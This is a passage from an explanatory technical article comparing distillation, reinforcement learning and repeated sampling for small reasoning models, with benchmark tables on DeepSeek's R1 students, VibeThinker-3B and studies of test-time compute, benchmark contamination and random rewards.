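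| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation alone | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, with a lead of almost 26 points on the AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns that a larger base model discovers during reinforcement learning, and that a small model can copy but has trouble finding alone. They conclude that small models trained by reinforcement learning would need enormous computing power and might still not match distilled ones. They add that going beyond the best existing models may require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

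DeepSeek's other results support this explanation. Reinforcement learning alone took V3-Base to 77.9% on the AIME and Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0%, 31 points apart. After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples instead, the same two models scored 78.1% and 72.6%, less than six points apart. Size therefore mattered much more for discovering good reasoning than for imitating it. Pre-training may explain some of the difference, since different companies trained the two base models.

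The 32-billion-parameter model generated over five million attempts during reinforcement learning, while its distilled counterpart needed only a few passes over 800,000 finished solutions. But distillation also depended on R1, whose own training took millions of attempts.

### A study with the opposite result

In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning usually beats distillation. They were studying how AI companies can stop rivals from distilling their models, and wanted to know whether a rival would have reason to train further after distilling. They trained eight base models with each method on the same questions. The table gives average scores on GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500. The three largest models have no result for the two methods combined because the researchers lacked the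 computing power.

| Base model | Before | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
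| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

They also tested existing models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's comparison. DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6%, while a model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. A third model, also trained by reinforcement learning but probably on questions that were too easy, averaged only 85.1%. Whether reinforcement learning beats distillation at this size therefore depends on the reinforcement learning run.

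The two studies tested distillation under very different conditions. DeepSeek's students learned from 800,000 solutions by a model with 671 billion parameters. Most of Javaheri and colleagues' students learned from a 14-billion-parameter model, which wrote one solution to each of roughly 8,000 questions, and they trained on each solution once. Their reinforcement learning used the same questions but let the model try each one many times, so the two methods differed in computation and in the number of solutions the model learned from.

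The test settings also differed. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, a third of the average length of the math solutions used to train R1's students, whereas DeepSeek allowed 32,768. Javaheri's team also had models always choose the most probable token, which DeepSeek avoided because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more. Both choices probably put the model distilled from R1 at a disadvantage. It scored 90.2% on MATH-500, compared with the 94.3% DeepSeek reported for its 32-billion-parameter student.

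On MATH-500, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B led the distilled model by 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Javaheri and colleagues did not test the models on the AIME, where DeepSeek had found the largest gap. DAPO's developers reported 50% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 47% from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run and far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

The one exception in the table also fits DeepSeek's results, because DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model often solves problems by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. This gives the right answer fairly often, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit, while distillation replaced it with the teacher's ordinary reasoning.

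So the two studies are compatible. Distillation works better when the teacher is far stronger than the student and has written a great many solutions, and the problems need long reasoning. When the teacher is only moderately stronger and the solutions are few and short, the student can learn more from its own attempts. Wherever Javaheri and colleagues tried both methods in sequence, the combination had the best average.

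Combining distillation with reinforcement learning works because they improve different things. Distillation did more for pass@k at high *k*, so the student could solve a wider range of problems at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning did more for pass@1. After distillation, the model sometimes solves harder problems, and reinforcement learning can then make it solve them more often.

### Learning from long solutions

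When Javaheri and colleagues replaced their 14-billion-parameter teacher with a stronger one, the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average score of the distilled Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.1% to 76.1%. Two earlier studies had found that small models often have trouble with long chains of thought, particularly when trained on only a few thousand.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes at length and rechecks its work, and the other from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short solutions. The scores are averages over five math tests, from GSM8K to the AIME.

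| Student | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long solutions. The differences near the crossover are too small to show exactly where it lies. The models always chose the most probable token in these tests, so repetition may account for some of the small models' losses. The size of the teacher mattered less. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with a 72-billion-parameter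 one, but the 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the larger teacher.

Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained only on short ones. Training on long solutions also hurt a small math-specialised model much less than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that small general models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a long argument. This may be one reason DeepSeek's smallest students, which started from Qwen2.5-Math, learned so well.

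The amount of training data also matters. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's solutions. With 8,000 solutions, accuracy dropped across all model families and sizes. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. More data reversed the decline, and larger models needed less of it. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 solutions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. But two of the smallest models never recovered. With all 220,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-0.5B had gone from 14% to 11% and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

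Luo and colleagues think that small models pick up the style of long reasoning before its substance. After training on only 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which the Qwen models reconsidered their work rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the two model sizes for which they compared lengths, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than others, which gives mistakes more chances to accumulate. To test this without requiring the models to interpret a problem, they gave them arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B could already do much of this arithmetic, but after training on 8,000 long solutions, its accuracy dropped by 30% and its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

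Models can also correct errors when they recheck their steps, so length alone doesn't cause the decline. Models trained on 64,000 solutions checked their work more effectively than those trained on 8,000, and their answers became shorter and more accurate. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, far more than a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs to recover. Li and colleagues used 7,500, and Javaheri and colleagues used roughly 8,000, both in the range where long solutions do the most harm.

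### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student model is trained only to continue text that its teacher wrote. When it later works through a problem by itself and makes a mistake, it has to continue from text that the teacher would rarely have written. This happens more often in longer solutions.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead. The student writes a solution, and the teacher reads it and computes, at every token, how probable it would have considered that token. If the student gave its token probability *p* and the teacher gave it probability *q*, the penalty is

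log(*p* / *q*).

The penalty is zero where the student and teacher agree. If the student chose to multiply with probability 0.5 at a point where the teacher would have done so with probability 0.005, the penalty is log 100, or about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole attempt. The teacher's probabilities can show the exact step where a long solution went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning would only give the whole failed solution a single reward of 0.

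Averaged over the student's attempts, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ordinary distillation minimises the divergence in the other direction, from teacher to student, which becomes very large if the student almost never writes something that the teacher often does. The student therefore has to imitate all the teacher's methods, including those it can't carry out reliably. With on-policy distillation, it can learn one good method and ignore the others. Javaheri and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a bonus for keeping answers varied also minimises the divergence from the student to a teacher, in this case an ideal one that strongly prefers correct answers. They give this as a reason reinforcement learning improves pass@1 more than ordinary distillation.

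On-policy distillation requires the teacher to run throughout the student's training, while ordinary distillation can reuse a fixed set of solutions. Reading an attempt is faster than writing one, since the teacher can process all its tokens at once. The developers also need the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, which companies with closed models generally do not provide. In its simplest form, the method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

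Alibaba's Qwen3 team reported in 2025 that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Further reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%. On-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth as much computing time as reinforcement learning, not counting the time needed to train the teacher model.

### Dependence on the teacher

None of DeepSeek's six distilled models matched R1 in a single attempt on any of the three tests in the table above. TinyGSM's student model overtook its teacher, but only with a verifier and many more attempts. Distillation mainly passes on abilities that a large model already has. To get a better student, developers usually need a better teacher, further reinforcement learning, or more attempts at each question.

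The teacher must also be good at the task, and its developers need a way to recognise correct solutions. DeepSeek could check most of its math and programming examples automatically. In a field without a strong reasoning model or reliable answers, there would be little to distil. Access can be a problem too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only summaries of their models' reasoning, partly to prevent others from copying it.

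R1-Zero needed no teacher in this sense, because it learned from its own attempts at questions with checkable answers. But it started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did not get nearly as far with the same kind of training. V3-Base may also have learned indirectly from other large models. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its training data, though they say they did not add any on purpose.

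## VibeThinker-3B and the use of many attempts

In June 2026 the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a dense model with 3 billion parameters. It scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 94.2%. Weibo distilled stronger models and then used reinforcement learning, the order that also gave the best averages in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. Having the model try each problem 32 times raised its AIME score to 97.1%.

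### The recipe

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small Alibaba model for programming. They collected math problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with reliable tests, then rewrote these into many new problems. They had stronger models, which they do not name, attempt each new problem several times, and treated the majority answer as correct.

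The teachers then generated several solutions to each reasoning problem, and Weibo kept solutions that used different methods instead of choosing a single one. It removed solutions with wrong answers, programs that failed their tests, and any text that shared word sequences with the benchmarks. Weibo trained the student on the remaining solutions for five passes. For a second stage of two more passes, it kept only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that its earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

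During both stages, Xu and colleagues at Weibo saved copies of the model at intervals. For each subject, they picked the copy with the best pass@k, not the best pass@1, then merged the chosen copies' parameters into one model. They wanted reinforcement learning to have as many different correct solutions as possible to strengthen.

The reinforcement learning is a variant of DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, had introduced it for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It multiplies every advantage by a weight that depends on the problem. If *p* is the share of the model's attempts at problem *q* that are right, the weight is

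*w*(*q*) = exp(−γ*D*), where *D* = *p* log(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / 0.5).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's success rate on the problem and a rate of one half. It is zero when half the attempts are right, and about 0.69 when all or none are. The constant γ controls how quickly the weight falls as *p* moves away from one half. With γ = 5, a problem the model solves in 8 of 16 attempts has a weight of 1, one it solves in 4 has a weight of 0.52, and one it solves only once has a weight of 0.10.

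The weight changes which successes matter most. In DeepSeek's version, a single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.9, while each success on a problem solved half the time has an advantage of 1. With γ = 5, the weight cuts the 3.9 to about 0.4 and leaves the 1 unchanged. Xu and colleagues argue that problems the model solves about half the time are at the limit of its ability and that it learns the most from them. They do not report a run without the weight, so its effect on the final score is unknown.

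Training covered math first, then code, then science, and left out problems that the model always or never solved. From the start of training, the model could write up to 64,000 tokens. Weibo had started VibeThinker-1.5B with a limit of 16,000 and raised it later. But with the larger model, a tight early limit cut off good solutions and did damage that later training could not fully repair.

A further round of math training encouraged shorter solutions. Among the correct solutions to a problem, it raised the reward for shorter ones and lowered it for longer ones, by up to 0.2, while keeping the average the same. For example, two correct solutions of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens would earn 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each.

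Weibo had saved a copy of the model after training on each subject. For the self-distillation stage, it gathered correct solutions from all three copies and fine-tuned a single model on them, giving priority to solutions to which this model assigned a low probability. Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* (2026), calls this sensible, since the model has less to learn from a correct solution it already predicts easily. Weibo skipped the least probable solutions, which were often badly formatted or otherwise faulty.

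The last stage taught the model to follow instructions. Programs checked explicit demands, such as a required keyword or number of items, and reward models graded open-ended answers. On IFEval, which tests such demands, VibeThinker-3B scored 93.4%, about the same as Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

VibeThinker-1.5B, released in November 2025, was trained with a simpler version of this method and built on a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME and 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 79.8% and 70.0% for R1. Xu and colleagues estimate that its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost $7,800, compared with DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1. Neither figure includes pre-training, and the VibeThinker figure also leaves out the cost of building the stronger models it learned from. VibeThinker-3B scored 91.4% on the 2025 AIME, 17 points higher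 than VibeThinker-1.5B, but the two also differ in base model and training, so the gain does not measure the effect of size alone.

### Where it kept up and where it fell behind

The table compares both models with three much larger ones. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. OJBench, like LiveCodeBench, is a set of programming problems. All scores are percentages.

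| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size not published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2026 | – | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | – | 76.4 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 51.1 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
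| OJBench | – | 38.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.7 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B beats the large models only on the 2026 AIME and trails all three on every other test. Still, it is at most two points behind DeepSeek V3.2 on the other math tests and LiveCodeBench, which is remarkable for a model less than a two-hundredth of the size. The large models are also reasoning models with extensive training in math and code, so this is a harder comparison than the one between the small models distilled from R1 and GPT-4o, which answered in a few hundred tokens.

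Some rows compare slightly different things, because Weibo took the large models' scores from their developers' reports and public rankings. LiveCodeBench v6, for instance, has one version with 131 problems and another with 454. Xu and colleagues used the smaller version for VibeThinker-1.5B and noted that the larger one usually gives higher scores.

Weibo also tested the 3-billion-parameter model on eight programming contests that the website LeetCode held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model submitted four independent programs for each problem, or 128 in all. Of these, 123 passed LeetCode's hidden tests, compared with 116 for Kimi K2.5, 122 for GPT-5.2, 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were not tested. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, in which eight of the fourteen models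 scored exactly 12 out of 16. Most of the models probably failed the same hard problem on all four attempts.

### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain these results with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that solving problems with checkable answers depends on a compact set of reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, respecting constraints and correcting errors. Those skills fit into few parameters. Open-domain knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, so a model needs more parameters to cover more of them.

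The GPQA-Diamond result supports the hypothesis. VibeThinker-3B is 21.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on these graduate-level science questions, but within a few points of it on several math tests. The comparison between VibeThinker-1.5B and DeepSeek's smallest R1 student also supports the hypothesis, because both started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Weibo's model scored 51 points higher than DeepSeek's on the 2024 AIME, but only 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model evidently had a lot of room to improve at mathematical reasoning and less at science. Part of that difference must come from the training data, though, since Weibo concentrated on math and code.

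The OJBench results are a serious problem for the hypothesis. The benchmark uses questions from programming competitions, and a computer marks each solution by running it, so these are clearly among the tasks that should compress well. Yet VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20.2 points on OJBench, nearly as much as on GPQA-Diamond. The gap is proportionally wider on OJBench, where the small model reaches 66% of Gemini's score, compared with 76% on GPQA-Diamond.

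A defender could argue, perhaps correctly, that the small model lacks the knowledge of many specialised algorithms that the hardest programming problems require. But then a checkable answer would not be enough to identify which abilities can be compressed into a small model, and predicting which tasks suit one would require some other criterion.

Difficulty explains the math and coding scores better. On every math or coding test where Gemini 3 Pro scores above 80%, VibeThinker-3B is within about eight points of it. On OJBench, where Gemini solves fewer than 60% of the problems, the gap is more than twice as large. Easy tests leave little room for a gap, since no model can score above 100%.

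DeepSeek's R1 students, which all had the same training data, support the same conclusion. Going from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters added 28 points on GPQA-Diamond and 44 on the 2024 AIME. Among these models, size mattered at least as much for hard math as for science questions.

GPQA-Diamond scores also do not depend on size alone. In Xu and colleagues' tables, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2%, six points more than VibeThinker-3B with only a billion more parameters. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9%, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train models of several sizes in the same way and compare how fast each kind of score falls as the models get smaller.

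### Attempts in place of parameters

A user with a small model can use the computation it saves to make more attempts at each problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra attempts at 500 competition problems from MATH and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

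Snell and colleagues tried two ways of using the extra computation. In the first, a verifier scored every step of a solution, whereas the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues and of TinyGSM had chosen among finished solutions. To train this step-by-step verifier without human markers, they had the model complete a partial solution many times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. In a procedure called beam search, the model could then write several possible first steps, keep the ones with the highest scores, write several continuations of each, and repeat this until the solutions were finished.

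The second way was revision. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to improve on its earlier attempts. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to pick an answer from the whole series instead of always taking the last revision.

The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Problems were sorted into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, a long beam search made results worse because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as those that had only one or two steps or ended in pointless repetition. On the third and fourth groups, beam search beat choosing among complete solutions. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. Choosing the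 best method for each level of difficulty matched the accuracy of a fixed method that used up to four times as many attempts, although this doesn't count the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

For the comparison with the larger model, Snell and colleagues counted training as well as use. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, three times as many as writing a token. Suppose both models train on the same text, and the larger one has *M* times as many parameters. If *R* is the number of tokens that the larger model will write over its lifetime, divided by the number it trained on, the smaller model can write

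*M* + 3(*M* − 1) / *R*

times as many tokens for the same total computation. With *M* = 14, the number of attempts that the small model can afford for each answer from the large one varies enormously with how heavily people use it.

| Tokens written per token of training text (*R*) | Attempts the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model did better on easy and medium problems, especially when *R* was low. The larger model usually did better on the two hardest groups of problems, or with heavy use. A company that answers millions of questions a day would have a high *R*, so for hard questions it would do better to pay once for a larger model than to pay for extra attempts every time.

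Extra attempts fail on very hard problems because few or none of them produce a correct solution to select. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, at least one of 256 tries will almost certainly succeed. If its chance is 0.1%, there is a more than 75% chance that all 256 will fail, and if one does succeed, the verifier has to find it among 255 wrong solutions.

### A 1-billion-parameter model against 405 billion

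In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) pushed the exchange much further. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with step-by-step verifiers of 1.5 to 72 billion, mostly allowing up to 256 attempts per problem. For each model, they report the best combination of verifier and search method. The larger models in the table answered each problem once.

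| Model | Attempts | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | many | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | many | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| R1 | 1 | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The 1-billion-parameter model beats the 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, but by only four problems out of 500. On the harder AIME, it solves three problems, while the large model solves seven. The 3-billion-parameter model beats the large model on both tests, by two problems on the AIME.

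Llama 3.1 405B was also a weak baseline for its size. Qwen2.5-7B, with less than a fiftieth of the parameters, scored 76.8% on MATH-500 in a single attempt, so better training in math had already closed this gap without extra attempts. The small models also relied on separate verifier models, which the paper's title does not mention. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH-500 with a 72-billion-parameter verifier, ten times its own size, and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Even a 7-billion-parameter verifier does more than twice as much arithmetic per token as the 3-billion-parameter model whose work it checks.

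With good verifiers, Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters all scored between 90% and 92% on MATH-500. The smallest models gained most, with Llama 3.2 1B rising from 26.0% to 66.2%. On the AIME, the chance that at least one attempt was correct rose sharply with the number of attempts, but final scores rose much less because the verifiers often failed to identify the correct attempt. Some verifiers trained on another model's solutions did worse than a majority vote.

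The exchange also compared poorly with distillation on harder problems. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on MATH-500, where the distilled model scored 92.4% in one attempt. On the AIME, it reached only 36.7%, against the distilled model's 63.3%. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no single method of using extra computation was best for all of them. The best method depended on the kind of model, the difficulty of the problem and the amount of computation available.

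### Checking five claims in each attempt

VibeThinker-3B needs no separate verifier, because it checks its own work. Xu and colleagues have it write 32 solutions to a problem and pick out from each one the five claims on which the result most depends. The model then tries to confirm or refute each claim. If *v* is 1 for a claim that survives and 0 for one that does not, the reliability of a solution is

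*r* = ((*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄ + *v*₅) / 5)^5.

The method adds up the reliability scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. A solution scores 1 if none of its claims are refuted, 0.33 if one is and 0.08 if two are. Suppose 20 solutions reach one answer with two refuted claims each, and 5 solutions reach another with one refuted claim each. A majority vote would choose the first answer, but the second wins here, with a total of 1.64 against 1.56. Checking five short claims also takes far fewer tokens than rereading a whole solution.

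The method improved scores on every test where Weibo tried it. The AIME 2026 score rose from 94.3% to 97.1%, HMMT from 89.3% to 95.4% and IMO-AnswerBench from 76.4% to 80.6%. GPQA-Diamond rose only 2.7 points, to 72.9%, since a model that doesn't know a fact will rarely get it right by trying again. Xu and colleagues give no score for a plain majority vote over the same 32 solutions, so claim-checking may account for only part of the gain. The large models in their comparison had one attempt each and could also have gained from a vote.

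A single run of VibeThinker-3B is very cheap. It does about a twelfth of the arithmetic of an equally long run of a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as R1. Thirty-two runs reverse the advantage:

32 × 3 billion / 37 billion ≈ 2.6.

Over 32 runs, the small model does 2.6 times as much arithmetic as the large one does in a single run, not counting the arithmetic needed to check claims. The two do equal amounts when the small model runs about 12 times. The small model still needs less memory, because all 32 runs can share one copy of its parameters. Many attempts therefore suit someone with a modest computer and time to wait much better than a company with a data centre.

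### Thirty problems and a random seed

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on three math tests. Only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, changed between runs. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on the 2024 AIME. Running a model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to eight points.

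Several groups trained R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student further by reinforcement learning and reported improvements. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the resulting models under equal conditions, the improvements were no larger than the chance variation in the original student's scores. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

Averages over several attempts are much steadier. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (September 2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think averaged 71.2%, 72.1% and 70.0% on the 2026 AIME with three different seeds, using eight attempts at each problem. Weibo averaged over 64 attempts for the AIME, so the model's random choices leave an error of about half a percentage point.

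But more attempts can't make up for the small number of problems. If we treat the 30 problems as a sample of those the examiners might have set, a score of 94% has a standard error of up to four points. VibeThinker-3B and the three large models all scored within three points of one another on the 2026 AIME, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. The exams also differ from year to year. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 AIME exams than on others. IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 problems, gives a more dependable ranking, and VibeThinker-3B comes last of the four on it.

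### Problems the model had seen before

Both VibeThinker models descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and some Qwen2.5 models had trained on the tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a test problem and had them continue it in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest word for word after reading the first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
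|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Given the first 80% of each problem from the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30. It also answered 41.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 40% of each. It had no such success with the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release. Scores on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME are therefore doubtful evidence for any model built on Qwen2.5, and that includes VibeThinker-1.5B's score of 80.3% on the 2024 AIME.

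Xu and colleagues reply that their 1.5-billion-parameter model also did well on the 2025 AIME and HMMT, which did not exist when Alibaba released its base model in September 2024. That is a good answer for the base model, but it doesn't cover Weibo's own training data, which could have picked up the 2025 problems in the months before November. Weibo removed training examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but this filter, like DeepSeek's, misses paraphrases. Xu and colleagues also argue that the base model can't have been trained on the 2024 AIME because it scored only 6.7% on it. This argument is weaker, since a model can be trained on a problem without learning to produce its answer.

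### Training with random rewards

Another peculiarity of Qwen models is that they can improve when rewarded at random, whether or not their answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way by reinforcement learning, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If random rewards can produce most of the improvement, a rising score is poor evidence that a training method teaches a model to reason.

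*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, training pushes the probability back once it has risen or fallen by more than that. If a token starts at 0.5, training pushes it down when it rises above 0.6 and up when it falls below 0.4. If a token starts at 0.85, training can only push it up, because the upper limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason in code, which works well on MATH-500.

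Wu and colleagues blame contamination instead, and argue that random rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 operations that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined the model. They also found that the standard chat format lowers the Qwen base models' scores, so part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the format.

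Low starting scores are a wider problem in this field. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. A starting score that is too low makes training look more effective than it is.

Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and its researchers believe that their training data was free of contamination. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. One version had already been trained on 5 billion more tokens than the other, and the outcomes differed.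 The quality of the solutions can't explain the difference, so something in the state of the model must matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, considers it open, but reports that the gains largely vanish on the 2025 AIME and warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

Random rewards can't account for VibeThinker's scores as a whole. Weibo's training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the 2025 AIME from 4.3% to 74.4%, and the gains from random rewards mostly disappear on that test. But the random-reward results make it harder to tell whether particular ingredients, such as the weight *w*(*q*), contributed to the improvement. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) ask for several controls before a training method is credited with an improvement, including a comparison at equal computation, tests both older and newer than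 the model, and a replication outside the Qwen family. VibeThinker has passed the test on newer problems, but both of its versions are Qwen models.

The LeetCode contests are the best evidence against contamination, because the last of them ended only two weeks before Weibo published its results. The base model can't have seen the problems, and the later training data almost certainly didn't include them. The 2026 AIME is weaker evidence because it took place about four months before publication. New problems also rule out the recalled answers that Wu and colleagues suspect are behind the gains from random rewards. But the contests had only 32 different problems, so the results are still noisy, and VibeThinker-3B's 123 is effectively the same as GPT-5.2's 122 or Gemini 3 Flash's 124. The problems were also fairly easy for current models, with all fourteen passing on at least three quarters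 of their submissions. The contests therefore can't show whether VibeThinker-3B would keep up on new problems as hard as those in OJBench.

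## Medicine and finance: general models against domain models

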